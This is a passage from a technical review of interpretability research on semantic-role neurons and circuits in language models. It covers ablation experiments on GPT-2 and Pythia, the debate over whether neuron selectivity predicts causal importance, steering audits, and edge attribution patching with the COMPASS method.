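| GPT-2 Small (124M parameters) | Agent | −9.4 ± 2.1 | +0.1 ± 0.8 |
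| GPT-2 Medium (355M) | Agent | −0.8 ± 0.7 | 0.0 ± 0.5 |
| Pythia-70M | Agent | −8.3 ± 1.3 | −0.4 ± 0.8 |
| Pythia-160M | Agent | −1.5 ± 1.1 | +0.2 ± 0.5 |
| Pythia-410M | Agent | +0.5 ± 1.5 | +0.1 ± 0.6 |
| GPT-2 Small | Time | −0.5 ± 0.7 | 0.0 ± 0.5 |
| GPT-2 Medium | Time | −3.9 ± 1.6 | +0.4 ± 0.6 |
| Pythia-410M | Time | −1.2 ± 0.9 | +0.2 ± 0.3 |

These results are much better than those from the four custom models. In the smallest model of each family, removing the agent neurons clearly reduced F1 on agents, and by far more than removing random neurons did, so the networks depended on something in those neurons. However, the random neurons were not matched for activity, and there are no published scores for other roles, so it is unclear whether the effect was specific to agents.

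The effect on agents then fades as the models get larger, but it does not reverse. The only positive figure, +0.5 for Pythia-410M, has a 95% interval of about −1.4 to +2.4 if the standard deviation is across five seeds. The effect is still slightly negative in GPT-2 Medium. Griffiths and Musolesi often describe the pattern as "sign attenuation", which is reasonable, but they also write that the sign reversal replicates in these models. No gain in the table is close to the 14.4 points in their own Medium model.

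Ablation with and without retraining can give different results without either being wrong, so the results from the public models neither support nor disprove the reversal. The one fine-tuning run is therefore the only substantial evidence that agent neurons interfere.

Removing time neurons had less consistent effects in these models than the custom results suggested. It had no clear effect in GPT-2 Small but reduced F1 on time by 3.9 points in GPT-2 Medium. Removing agent neurons, by contrast, had a smaller effect in GPT-2 Medium than in GPT-2 Small. In Pythia-410M, the effect of removing time neurons was small and only just distinguishable from zero. The paper gives no time results for the two smaller Pythia models.

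In each case, Griffiths and Musolesi trained the part that produces the answer with five seeds on top of the same pretrained network. The error bars therefore include variation in that part, but not variation from pretraining GPT-2 Small again. The paper gives no starting F1 for these tests, so a loss of 9.4 points could be most of the model's knowledge of agents or a modest part of it.

### Whether larger models lost a smaller share of neurons

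A simpler explanation for the fading effect is that at most 20 neurons were selected per layer, so the ablations removed a smaller share of the larger models.

The fraction of neurons zeroed can matter a lot. In *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs* (2025), zeroing the most active 1% of neurons reduced performance on medical tasks by 20%, while zeroing 5% reduced it by 62.6%.

Griffiths and Musolesi do not state whether they kept the limit of 20 for GPT-2 and Pythia. They probably did, because they write that they replicated the ablation protocol and mention only one difference, the lack of retraining. The table assumes this limit and uses the standard layer widths of the public models. Its shares are upper limits because the 20 places are divided among all the roles, and Griffiths and Musolesi did not publish how many agent neurons they removed from each model.

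| Model | Neurons per layer | 20 neurons as a share | Effect on agents | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 512 | 3.9% | −2.9 | Yes |
| Small | 1,024 | 2.0% | −1.9 | Yes |
| Base | 2,048 | 0.98% | +1.9 | Yes |
| Medium | 3,072 | 0.65% | +14.4 | Yes |
| Pythia-70M | 2,048 | 0.98% | −8.3 | No |
| GPT-2 Small | 3,072 | 0.65% | −9.4 | No |
| Pythia-160M | 3,072 | 0.65% | −1.5 | No |
| GPT-2 Medium | 4,096 | 0.49% | −0.8 | No |
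| Pythia-410M | 4,096 | 0.49% | +0.5 | No |

Part of the pattern tracks the share of neurons ablated. Within each public family, the effect on agents shrinks as that share falls, and the two models with the smallest share have effects near zero.

Dose, the share of neurons removed, cannot be the whole explanation. GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M have the same number of layers, the same number of neurons per layer and the same limit, but the effect is six times as large in GPT-2 Small. In Pythia, halving the share from 0.98% to 0.49% eliminated an effect of 8.3 points, whereas a proportional fall would have left half of it. Dose also cannot explain why the effect of time neurons grew in GPT-2 as the share fell. Nor does it account for the gain in the custom Medium model, because removing fewer helpful neurons should do less harm, not improve the model.

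Removing a small share of neurons can also do great damage if it includes the right ones. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) traced the collapse of two Llama models, with about 1 and 3 billion parameters, to four neurons in each. PCA selects neurons that vary a lot, and in larger models, which have wider layers, these may have less to do with agents. Griffiths and Musolesi could separate the effect of the share removed from the effect of which neurons are chosen by removing 0.5%, 1%, 2% and 4% of each layer at every model size and measuring how selective the removed neurons are on new sentences.

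### Interference and redundancy

Griffiths and Musolesi mention redundancy and interference together, but these predict different results. Removal should have little or no effect if other neurons can replace the missing ones, but it should improve the model's performance if the removed neurons were pushing it towards wrong answers.

Redundancy is a plausible reason for the fading effect in GPT-2 and Pythia. Shilov and colleagues give an example from Llama-3.1-8B, where a group of six neurons affects whether the model uses "an" before a vowel. One of the six has a strong effect by itself, but removing it from the full group barely changes the prediction. Removing that neuron and a second one gave a KL divergence of 0.65, where zero means the predicted probabilities stayed the same, and removing a third raised it to 2.20. A larger model with more redundancy could depend on agent neurons as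 a group and still show no effect from losing 20 neurons per layer.

Interference is possible in principle, but it does not easily explain the gain in the Medium model. If the "agent" neurons really respond to grammatical subjects, they would favour "the child" in "The child was bitten by the dog", where the answer is "the dog", and removing them would help. But they would also favour the right answer in active sentences like "The dog bit the child", which are much more common in English. Removing them should therefore lose more agents than it gains. A net gain of 15 would require the neurons to be misleading more often than helpful, and it is not clear why training would lead to this.

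If the interference explanation is right, removing the neurons from a finished Medium model should improve its answers about agents, and amplifying them should make the answers worse. The gain should appear in most repeated runs, and removing random neurons should not produce it. Without a random control for the four custom models, even a repeatable gain could result from removing any neurons at all. This is a real possibility, given the 22 extra answers after removing manner neurons.

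### Removing whole layers

Griffiths and Musolesi also removed whole attention and feed-forward blocks, one at a time, and measured the effect on agents. They ran this test with three seeds in their own models and GPT-2, then counted how many blocks accounted for 80% of the total effect.

| Model | Blocks in the model | Blocks needed for 80% of the effect | Share of blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 4 | 2.3 | 58% |
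| Small | 8 | 4.7 | 58% |
| Base | 12 | 6.3 | 53% |
| Medium | 16 | 7.3 | 46% |
| GPT-2 Small | 24 | 11.3 | 47% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 48 | 21.3 | 44% |

They interpret this as a shift from concentrated to distributed organisation, but the number of blocks rises only because larger models have more of them. If every block mattered equally, a model would need 80% of its blocks, which is about 3 in the Tiny model and 38 in GPT-2 Medium. Measured as a share of the model's blocks, the effect is slightly more concentrated in the larger networks. The difference is small, and the measure is crude for a model with only four blocks, so the safest interpretation is that the organisation changes little with size.

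A separate test found, for each role, the layer whose removal most reduced that role's score in the custom models. The table gives the layer, counting from 0, and the change in points.

| Role | Tiny | Small | Base | Medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 0 (−17) | 1 (−12) | 1 (−6) | 0 (−13) |
| Manner | 1 (−18) | 3 (−24) | 0 (−11) | 5 (−5) |
| ARG2 | 0 (−14) | 0 (−4) | 0 (−12) | 0 (−5) |
| Time | 1 (−6) | 1 (−9) | 4 (−3) | 0 (−6) |

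These results do not fit with the neuron ablations. Removing a layer lowered the Tiny model's location score by 17 points, but in the neuron experiment the intact Tiny model scored zero on location, so its score could not fall. Also, none of the four location figures corresponds to a whole number of answers out of 28. The layer test must have used different runs, different examples or a different way of scoring. Under those conditions the models could evidently answer some questions about location and manner, so the zeros in the neuron experiment are even less likely to be evidence of how the models represent these roles.

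Layer 0 or 1 is the most important in 13 of the 16 cases. This is weak evidence that role encoding begins early, because four of those cases come from the Tiny model, which has only those two layers. Removing an early layer also disturbs the input to every later one, so it would probably harm almost any task. For manner in the Small model, the most important layer is the last, although most of the manner neurons are in the first two. Each entry is also the largest effect among all the layers of a model in a single run, so it is probably an overestimate.

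Classifiers trained on individual layers detect role information best at different depths in different public models. The best layer is 92% of the way through GPT-2 Small and 71% of the way through GPT-2 Medium. In Pythia, the best layer is much earlier, and it moves later rather than earlier as the models grow, from 17% of the way through the smallest model to 33% and then 42%.

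## Does selectivity predict causal importance? Evidence from other networks

Griffiths and Musolesi chose which neurons to ablate by their loadings and reported no selectivity scores for them, so their ablations cannot show whether selective neurons matter more than others. Researchers have debated this question since 2018, first for image classifiers and later for language models.

### The dispute over image classifiers

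Morcos and colleagues used their selectivity index to test whether selective units matter more. They set one unit at a time to zero and measured how much the loss rose over the whole test set. In a convolutional network, a unit is one filter's output across the whole image. In a small network for handwritten digits, selectivity and importance had a rank correlation of only 0.095. In an 11-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the correlation was −0.428, so removing selective units tended to do less harm. Early layers accounted for most of this negative correlation, and later layers showed no relationship. In a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, removing selective units did no more harm than removing unselective ones.

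Morcos and colleagues suggested that highly selective units might even be harmful, and that studying them could mislead researchers. But their experiment measured only each unit's effect on overall performance, and a unit that matters a great deal for one class can have almost no effect on an average over 1,000 classes.

In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) removed individual units and measured the change in accuracy on each class separately. In AlexNet, trained on photographs of 365 kinds of places, removing a unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowered accuracy by 23 points on youth hostels and 15 on bedrooms. Because these are only two of 365 classes, their combined 38-point drop accounts for only about 0.1 points of the overall change. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls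 lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points.

Across all units, removing the more selective ones reduced overall accuracy less, as Morcos and colleagues had found. It also reduced accuracy more for the most affected class, which is compatible with that finding.

However, measuring only the worst-affected class exaggerates the harm. If removing a unit changed 5% of answers at random, with as many gains as losses, the worst of 365 classes with 200 test images each would typically lose almost 5 percentage points of accuracy by chance. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes and 50 images each, the worst class would lose about 10. Zhou and colleagues had a good control for this. They rotated the layer's activations at random, set one of the new coordinates to zero and rotated the activations back. Removing these random directions harmed the worst-affected class less than removing real units did, so chance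 alone does not explain the result.

Selectivity was a much poorer guide to which class would be worst affected. Zhou and colleagues used three copies of the network to train a classifier that predicted this class from a unit's selectivity for every class. On two other copies, the classifier was right for only 38% of units, though this is far better than guessing among 365 classes.

Zhou and colleagues also removed units in sequence, each time choosing the one whose removal most reduced accuracy on a given class. Removing five units this way lowered accuracy on the class by an average of 28 points, while removing random units made almost no difference. This shows that a class can depend heavily on a few units, but not that those units are selective, because they were chosen for their effect on accuracy.

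### Training networks with less selectivity

Single-unit ablation also cannot show whether a network needed to learn selective units in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, tested this by adding the average selectivity index to the training objective:

$$\text{loss} = \text{classification loss} - \alpha \times \text{mean selectivity index} .$$

A negative $\alpha$ discourages selectivity and a positive one encourages it. The experiment used 20 networks at each setting. For ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, reducing the mean index from 0.35 to 0.22 raised accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. Accuracy returned to its original level at an index of 0.12, and fell as the index dropped below about 0.10. Encouraging selectivity reduced accuracy even at the weakest setting, and to about 25% at the strongest.

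However, a network could lower its index without losing any information about classes. For example, a unit with an activation of 1 on one class and 0 on all others has an index of 1. Adding 6 to every activation lowers the index to (7 − 6)/(7 + 6), or 0.08, but the next layer can subtract the 6. Leavitt and Morcos did not discuss this case, but they compared networks using a similarity measure that ignores rotations and constant shifts, and found that suppressing selectivity had changed the activations in ways beyond these. They also searched for the weighted sum of units with the highest index. Suppressing selectivity lowered that maximum too, except in the last two convolutional layers, where it hardly changed.

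These networks evidently did not need all the selectivity that networks normally learn. But a network trained without selective units may solve the task differently, so this is not evidence that ordinary networks make no use of their selective units.

The importance of selective units may also depend on the stage of training. In *On the Special Role of Class-Selective Neurons in Early Training* (2023), Ranadive and colleagues studied ResNet-50 networks as they learned ImageNet. Selective units appeared in the first few passes through the data and then became less common. Removing them during this early period harmed the network. Suppressing selectivity from the start also harmed the final network, but suppressing it later had little effect. Ablating units in a finished network cannot reveal this kind of early role. The experiments do not explain how early selectivity helps. Nobody has repeated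 them on role neurons, so it is unknown whether the same pattern occurs in language models.

### Encoding and use in language models

In *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (2022), Antverg and Belinkov distinguished the neurons that encode a linguistic property from the neurons the model uses for it, a distinction researchers often overlook. The usual method was to rank neurons with a classifier and then judge the ranking by how well the same classifier could predict the property from the top neurons. A good classifier can make a poor ranking look good, and even a good ranking only identifies where the information is. Antverg and Belinkov compared three ranking methods, intervened on the top neurons and showed that the information neurons encode is not the same as the information the model uses.

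Earlier ablations gave mixed results. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) cites one study in which removing neurons selective for linguistic features did more harm than removing less selective ones, and another in which removing a well-known "sentiment neuron" barely affected the network's ability to detect sentiment. More recently, the sense-selective neurons in GPT-2 did matter, at least for one of the two meanings tested.

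### Grammar neurons

Saki Norouzi, Masjedi and Hitzler (2025) found a much larger effect in Llama-3-8B in *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs*. They gave the model unfinished sentences whose next word was clearly a noun, verb, adjective or adverb. For each sentence, they estimated how much every feed-forward neuron contributed to the prediction. They kept the neurons that were often among the top contributors for at least one category, then used a chi-squared test to discard those that contributed about equally to all four. This left 5,228 neurons, or 1.1% of the total.

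They disabled all of these neurons together and counted how often the predicted word changed category. As a control, they disabled the same number of random neurons in each layer.

| Original category | Changed after removing selected neurons | Changed after removing random neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Adjective | 59.2% | 4.1% |
| Verb | 46.3% | 4.5% |
| Adverb | 37.0% | 0.85% |
| Noun | 22.3% | 4.9% |
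| Average | 41.2% | 3.6% |

The model clearly depended on these neurons, but the experiment doesn't show that it depended on them specifically for grammar, because a badly damaged model would also predict words from the wrong category. Removing only the verb neurons and checking all four categories would be a better test, although many of the neurons belonged to more than one category.

The study is also weak evidence about selectivity measured by activation. Saki Norouzi and colleagues first chose neurons by their estimated contribution to the output, so removing them unsurprisingly changed the output.

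### Narrative neurons

Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms*, chose neurons by activation alone, which makes their study a better test. Each text had a score from 1 to 5 for how much it read like a story, which was the average of its ratings for agency, the sequence of events and the world described. Using 13,530 texts rated by a language model, they selected every neuron whose average activation had a rank correlation of at least 0.5 with this score. They removed these neurons and tested the models on 394 other texts rated by people.

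The last two columns show the correlation between a text's story score and how much worse the model became at predicting it.

| Model | Neurons removed | Share of neurons | Selected neurons | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 2,534 | 6.9% | 0.84 | −0.04 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 3,470 | 1.4% | 0.65 | 0.02 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,157 | 0.9% | 0.65 | 0.01 |

Because the selection and test data were separate, chance selection cannot explain these correlations. But the way the neurons were chosen makes some correlation likely. If a neuron has an activation of 1.0 on a story and 0.2 on an instruction manual, setting it to zero removes a contribution five times as large on the story as on the manual. Neurons that respond to the past tense or to quotation marks could produce the same pattern. The random sets matched the selected ones only in number, so comparing against them does not rule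 this out. The correlations also show only which texts were most affected, not how large the effect was.

The models' own writing provides further evidence. When Liu and colleagues removed the selected neurons from Gemma, the agency scores of its stories fell by 0.67 points, compared with 0.11 for random neurons. In Llama, they fell by 0.43, compared with 0.04. The effects were much smaller on a test of choosing the right ending for an English story. Gemma's score fell 1.3 percentage points more than when random neurons were removed, and Llama's showed no detectable difference.

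Removing features from sparse autoencoders had larger effects. Liu and colleagues assigned each feature to the rating it correlated with most, then removed one group at a time. They published a full matrix of the results, the kind that is missing for role neurons. The table shows how the scores of Gemma's stories changed.

| Features removed | Agency | Events | World |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency (1,016 features) | −2.48 | −1.96 | −1.60 |
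| Events (549) | −1.19 | −1.55 | −0.92 |
| World (964) | −1.10 | −1.17 | −0.77 |

The agency and event features each harmed their own rating more than the other two ratings. Compared with the other feature groups, the agency features did the most harm to all three ratings, including events, and the world features did the least, even to the world rating.

### The audit of 17 models

*When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) gives the most direct warning about selective neurons. It re-examines four claims about brain-like representations in 17 language models, from 0.6 to 72 billion parameters, to see which hold up under better controls.

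For neurons selective for single concepts, such as Paris, Wu and colleagues compared scores on the examples used to choose the neurons with scores on new examples. The typical d-prime fell by two thirds, from about 6 to about 2, though they describe this as roughly halving. These figures come from one "representative model". For several concepts, the score on new examples was below the baseline from pseudo-concepts. A d-prime of 2 is still high. If activations are normally distributed, such a neuron's activation would be higher on a random example of its concept than on a random other example about 92% of the time.

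Even so, holding one of the most selective neurons at a fixed value did not make the model write about the concept. It only made the output worse. What did work was adding a direction across many units to the residual stream:

$$h' = h + c\,\lVert h\rVert\,\hat d .$$

Here $h$ is the stream vector, $\hat d$ is a unit vector pointing from the average for neutral sentences to the average for sentences about the concept, and $c$ sets the strength. Adding the Paris direction to Llama-3.1-8B with $c = 0.2$ turned an ordinary morning scene into one with a view of the Eiffel Tower. When $c$ was raised to $0.35$, the model mostly repeated the word "Parisian".

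The single-neuron test shows that these neurons are not sufficient to produce a concept, but they could still be necessary. An intervention that is too strong can also spoil the output even when its direction is right, as the repeated "Parisian" shows.

Three of the four larger claims changed with the method of measurement:

| Claim | What Wu and colleagues varied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Larger models are easier to steer towards a concept | Units of strength, layer and scoring method | No detectable trend with size after correction |
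| Neurons for numbers rise or fall steadily with the number | How they ranked the neurons | Another ranking also found neurons that peak at a middle value |
| English and Chinese each have their own neurons | How they ranked the neurons | The evidence for each language changed |
| A linear classifier can read a city's location | Model family and size | Held in all 17 models |

The steering result matters for comparing role-selective neurons in small and large models. In the original units, the same steering strength moved the residual stream by 12% to 27% of its length, depending on the model, and steering seemed to get stronger with size. When Wu and colleagues scaled the steering vector to the length of the stream and chose the layer and strength on separate concepts, steering worked in every model. Across five Qwen3 models, the estimated change was +0.31 for each doubling in size (95%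 interval −0.11 to +0.73), so a moderate increase remains possible. Griffiths and Musolesi's limit of 20 neurons per layer has a similar problem, because it is an intervention of a different size in each model.

Only the city result held throughout. Because it involved no intervention, it shows that the models encode locations but doesn't establish whether they use them.

### Ranking by activation or by gradient

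The language neurons show how much the choice of ranking can matter. One ranking used the difference in a neuron's activation between Chinese and English. The other multiplied its activation by the gradient of the loss, which estimates what would happen if the neuron were set to zero. If $g$ is again the gradient of the loss $L$ with respect to the feed-forward block's output, then for small changes

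$$L(a_i = 0) - L(a_i) \;\approx\; -a_i\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial a_i} \;=\; -a_i\,(g\cdot v_i) .$$

For example, suppose one neuron has an activation of 2.0 and $g\cdot v_i = -0.01$, while another has an activation of 0.4 and $g\cdot v_i = -0.5$. Removing them would raise the loss by about 0.02 and 0.2, respectively. Ranking by activation puts the first neuron higher, although removing it raises the loss by only a tenth as much.

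Wu and colleagues removed the top neurons for each language and checked whether performance dropped more in that language than in the other. The table shows how many models had a significant result.

| Ranking | Models tested | Chinese neurons | English neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation × gradient | 17 | 17 | 5 |
| Difference in activation | 9 | 7 | 7 |

The gradient ranking seemed to find reliable language-specific neurons only for Chinese, while the activation ranking worked equally well for both languages. Wu and colleagues call this a reversal, but by these counts the difference between the languages disappears. The test used only 12 sentences per language and the comparison covers nine models, so it is better evidence that the method matters than that either result is right.

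Gradient rankings have weaknesses too. Wu and colleagues ranked neurons by the size of the product and ignored its sign, so a neuron that makes predictions worse can rank as high as one that improves them. The estimate can also be wrong for large changes, because the gradient only describes the model's behavior near the current activation. Integrated gradients, the method used to find the grammar neurons, reduces this problem by averaging the gradient at several points between zero and the actual activation. These rankings already estimate the effect of removing a neuron, so a large ablation effect confirms the estimate but does not show that activation alone would have found the same neurons.

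### Why the results differ

The same formula explains much of the disagreement over image classifiers. Suppose one neuron has an activation of 2.0 on its preferred class and zero on the rest, while another has an activation of 0.4 on every class. If both have the same effect per unit of activation, removing the selective neuron does five times as much harm to its preferred class as removing the other. But with 365 equally common classes, the selective neuron's average activation is 2.0/365, or about 0.0055, so removing it does 1/73 as much harm overall. Selectivity can therefore predict harm to one class while being negatively related to overall harm.

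The contrast is weaker for roles because there are fewer roles than classes. If the same selective neuron preferred agents, which make up 20.8% of the answers, its average activation would be 0.42. Removing either neuron would then do about the same overall harm, but removing the selective one would still do five times as much harm on agents as removing the other. Scoring each role separately is therefore still necessary, although an overall score would hide less of the effect than it does with 365 classes.

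Removing one neuron also tests something different from removing thousands, because redundancy can hide the effect of losing one. Removing 6.9% of GPT-2 Small's feed-forward neurons leaves fewer substitutes, but it is also a much larger disturbance than removing the 0.65% or less that Griffiths and Musolesi probably removed. Neither the grammar nor the narrative study used activity-matched controls to account for this.

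Finally, a neuron's activation affects the output only if later parts of the network use it, and the important step may happen elsewhere. Issam, Semerci and colleagues (*A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models*, 2026) identified units involved in English grammar in small GPT-2 models trained on two languages, then removed them. They attribute the first language's influence on English to attention units in the deep layers, not to feed-forward neurons. A feed-forward neuron could therefore be selective for a grammatical pattern and still play little part in that influence.

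### When selectivity is useful evidence

Selectivity is most useful for making a shortlist of neurons to ablate. Running a model once over a set of sentences gives the activations of every neuron, whereas ablation takes a separate run for each neuron, or 4,096 runs in the Small model. An activation ranking can miss important neurons that are only weakly active, so the shortlist should also include some neurons chosen by gradient.

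Selectivity can also help rule out effects. If a neuron's activation is zero throughout an input, setting it to zero changes nothing. A neuron that is active only on pictures of beds cannot be responsible for recognising a waterfall in a picture without a bed. This reasoning is less helpful for semantic roles, because most sentences have an agent. In "Yesterday the baker cut the bread", an agent neuron is active on "the baker" even when the question is about time, so removing it could still affect the answer.

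Leavitt and Morcos propose a way to test whether a network relies on selective neurons. If it does, removing a neuron should reduce accuracy on inputs with that neuron's preferred feature, and removing more selective neurons should reduce it more. If the network instead relies on a pattern spread across neurons, removing that pattern should reduce accuracy more than removing single neurons.

Researchers could test this for role neurons by measuring each neuron's correlation with agents on one set of sentences and ablating the neuron on another. They would compare neurons in the same layer with similar activity, and check whether the correlation predicts how much more the ablation harms answers about agents than answers about other roles. A positive result would justify using selectivity to find important role neurons in that model, though each candidate would still need its own ablation.

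## Finding role mechanisms from causal effects instead of selectivity

A search that starts with selectivity can miss components that affect the model's predictions but respond only weakly to a role, and the search for role-selective neurons did not include attention. Researchers can instead start with a prediction that depends on a role, rank the model's components by their effect on it, and then examine what the top components respond to. The components and connections with the largest effects form a circuit.

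Aljaafari and colleagues searched for role circuits this way with a method called COMPASS. The components of these circuits are attention heads (the separate units within an attention block) and whole feed-forward blocks. Other work from 2026 ranks single neurons by their effects, but on tasks other than semantic roles.

### How edge attribution patching works

The direct way to find a circuit is to patch one connection at a time and measure how the prediction changes. Pythia-1B, the main model in the COMPASS experiments, has 144 attention heads and feed-forward blocks in total, which gives 9,720 possible connections between components in different layers. Each test takes a separate run, so testing every connection on hundreds of prompts would be very slow.

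Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) estimates all these effects together. It needs two prompts of equal length. For example, "The courier delivered the package to the" should continue with "office", and "The courier delivered the package with the" should continue with "truck". To find the connections that help the model predict "office", researchers treat the first prompt as clean and the second as corrupted. The loss $L$ is the negative log probability of "office".

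1. Run the model on both prompts and record the output $z_u$ of every component $u$.
2. Build five inputs between the two prompts by blending their embeddings: $x_k = x_{\text{corrupt}} + \tfrac{k}{5}(x_{\text{clean}} - x_{\text{corrupt}})$.
3. For each blend, calculate the gradient of the loss with respect to $s_v$, the input of each later component $v$.
4. Average the five gradients and multiply by the change in $u$'s output:

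$$S_{u\to v} = \left(z_u^{\text{corrupt}} - z_u^{\text{clean}}\right)\cdot \frac15\sum_{k=1}^{5}\frac{\partial L(x_k)}{\partial s_v} .$$

The score estimates how much the loss would rise if $v$ received the corrupted version of $u$'s output. A positive score means the connection helps the model predict "office".

The blends matter because the gradient on the clean prompt alone can be almost zero when the model is already confident. Suppose that one connection carries the whole difference between the prompts, and that the logit for "office" is 6 above that of the only other candidate on the clean prompt and 2 below it on the corrupted one. The loss then rises by 2.12 from the clean prompt to the corrupted one. The gradient on the clean prompt predicts a rise of only 0.02, while the average over five evenly spaced blends predicts 1.44. The average is still a third too low, so researchers need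 to check the top connections by intervening on them.

### Circuits for eight roles

Aljaafari and colleagues used templates to build pairs of prompts that differ only in the words that signal the role, which they call role-cross minimal pairs. They tested three Pythia models (14M, 410M and 1B) and a Llama model with about 1 billion parameters. They kept a pair only if the model's top prediction was right for both prompts, which left 459 to 1,502 pairs per role in each model. For each role, they selected the 200 strongest connections and ranked the components by the total size of their connections' scores.

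The table shows the results for the fully trained Pythia-1B. The component counts come from a smaller set of each circuit's strongest connections.

| Role | Components | Attention heads among them | Share of attribution in the top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path | 18 | 2 | 88.9% |
| Goal | 18 | 3 | 93.1% |
| Topic | 19 | 4 | 90.8% |
| Source | 19 | 5 | 91.7% |
| Instrument | 20 | 4 | 91.7% |
| Location | 20 | 4 | 89.7% |
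| Beneficiary | 22 | 6 | 90.6% |
| Time | 22 | 7 | 91.0% |

They conclude that roles depend on compact circuits because 20 components hold 89% to 92% of the attribution for the four roles they discuss most. But they calculated these percentages over only the 200 connections they had already selected, which involve 31 to 36 components. If attribution were spread evenly over that many components, 20 of them would still hold 56% to 65%. The smallest model has only 30 heads and feed-forward blocks in total, so 20 components make up two thirds of the network.

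They also describe the overlap between roles as low, which is hard to reconcile with the component counts. Apart from heads, a circuit can contain only 18 components: the 16 feed-forward blocks, the input and the output. The Location circuit has 16 of these and the Time circuit has 15, so they must share at least 13. They also share two heads, in layers 12 and 14, each of which appears in at least seven of the eight circuits. This gives them at least 15 components in common out of at most 27. By the same arithmetic, every role's circuit includes at least 12 of the 16 feed-forward blocks. The differences between roles must lie mostly in the heads, in the strength of the connections, or in the internals of the blocks, which this method does not examine.

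A similar problem affects the comparison between models. Pythia-1B and the Llama model have the highest overlap, with a Jaccard index (shared components divided by all components in either set) of 0.51, or about 20 shared components for two sets of 30. Both models have 16 layers, so the 16 feed-forward blocks, the input and the output could account for 18 of the 20. Attention heads are numbered arbitrarily, so head 2 in one model has no particular relationship to head 2 in another. The overlap is therefore weak evidence that the models learned the same mechanism.

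The circuits have a causal effect. When Aljaafari and colleagues kept only the selected connections in Pythia-1B, the model retained about 64% of its accuracy on instruments and 78% on locations, measured against a fully ablated model. They report no comparison with random circuits of the same size and did not test whether removing one role's circuit harms the other roles.

### Whether structure comes before use

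Pythia's developers saved copies of the models throughout training, so Aljaafari and colleagues could follow the circuits as they formed. They recorded the training step at which each circuit's top 20 components became stable and the step at which the model began to depend on the circuit. The table gives both steps for the four roles where both are available in both models.

| Role | Needed (1B) | Stable (1B) | Needed (14M) | Stable (14M) |
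|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instrument | 32 | 128 | 0 | 2,000 |
| Location | 128 | 128 | 1,000 | 512 |
| Time | 512 | 5,000 | 71,000 | 512 |
| Goal | 0 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 512 |

Their main claim is that a circuit's structure stabilises before the model depends on it. This holds for three of these four roles in the smallest model, but for none in Pythia-1B. Pythia-1B depended on six of its eight circuits before they stabilised, and began to depend on the Location circuit at the same point as it stabilised. The Beneficiary circuit never met the criterion for dependence.

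The step 0 dates for instruments and goals are also implausible, because the weights are still random then and the model cannot yet need a circuit for either role. The test itself is one likely problem. Under the published formula, a circuit counts as necessary if it performs worse alone than the full model does, but that would only show that the circuit is insufficient.

The evidence better supports a weaker claim, that the circuits' structure and function change separately. The circuits shrank gradually during training, from 29–54 components to 31–36, while the accuracy they could achieve alone rose and fell sharply. For Beneficiary, this accuracy jumped at step 50,000, dropped, and then partly recovered.

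### What the prompts leave open

The model may not need to represent a semantic role to complete these prompts. It could have learned that "with the" often comes before tools and "about the" before topics, whatever the verb. Some of the template sentences make little sense, such as "The driver sent the wall to the", and the model can still predict "office" from the last two words.

To check for this, Aljaafari and colleagues replaced the prepositions with alternatives, such as "near the" for "in the" and "using the" for "with the". The circuits worked about as well, rising 2 points for instruments and falling 5 for locations. This suggests they do not depend on one exact phrase. But "near the" is also a strong sign of a place, so the model could still be relying on prepositions.

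A better test would keep the preposition and change the verb. "The chef cut the bread with the" should continue with a tool, such as "knife", while "The chef shared the bread with the" should continue with people, such as "guests". The prompts differ only in the verb, so a circuit that separates them must use it. Researchers would still need to test many verbs to rule out memorised phrases.

Agent and theme are missing from the eight roles because the templates use them as context. COMPASS therefore cannot provide evidence for or against the agent results, which are the strongest evidence that role-selective neurons matter. Passive templates could include agents, since the next noun should be an agent after "The package was delivered by the" and a goal after "The package was delivered to the".

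Keeping only the pairs a model gets right is a reasonable way to find a working mechanism, but it hides how often the mechanism works. Aljaafari and colleagues do not report how many pairs they discarded. The remaining pairs also differ from model to model, so some differences between models may come from the prompts.

### Location and time in the two studies

Location and Time are the only roles that both COMPASS and the neuron ablations cover. In the four custom models, removing time neurons slightly lowered the score on time, and removing location neurons changed nothing. COMPASS found circuits of similar size for the two roles in Pythia-1B, and the model began to depend on the Location circuit earlier in training.

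These results do not contradict each other. COMPASS used only correct predictions, while the custom models hardly ever identified a location correctly even before the ablation. The tasks also differ, since a model must produce a suitable place to choose "kitchen" after "in the" but only has to mark a phrase already in the sentence to answer a "where" question. Attention could also perform much of the computation, which an experiment that removes only feed-forward neurons would miss. Finally, the Location circuit contains almost all of Pythia-1B's feed-forward blocks, which is compatible with a few location neurons, thousands of weakly involved ones, or blocks that the model needs for any prediction.

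Aljaafari and colleagues find that Time uses seven attention heads and Location four. They argue that this difference reflects the difficulty of the roles rather than their frequency, because the prepositions for each role occur about 5,500 times per million tokens in a sample of the training data. But "at the" can introduce either a time or a place, so the two counts may include many of the same phrases. They also describe the Time circuit inconsistently, writing in one passage that training progressively eliminates its attention heads and in another that it has more heads than any other role.

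### Small circuits of neurons

The same approach can rank individual neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) applied it to subject-verb agreement, where the model should prefer "have" to "has" after "The secretaries near the cars". They ranked the feed-forward neurons of Llama 3.1 8B using 300 pairs of prompts that differed in whether the subject was singular or plural, then tested the top neurons on 40 new pairs.

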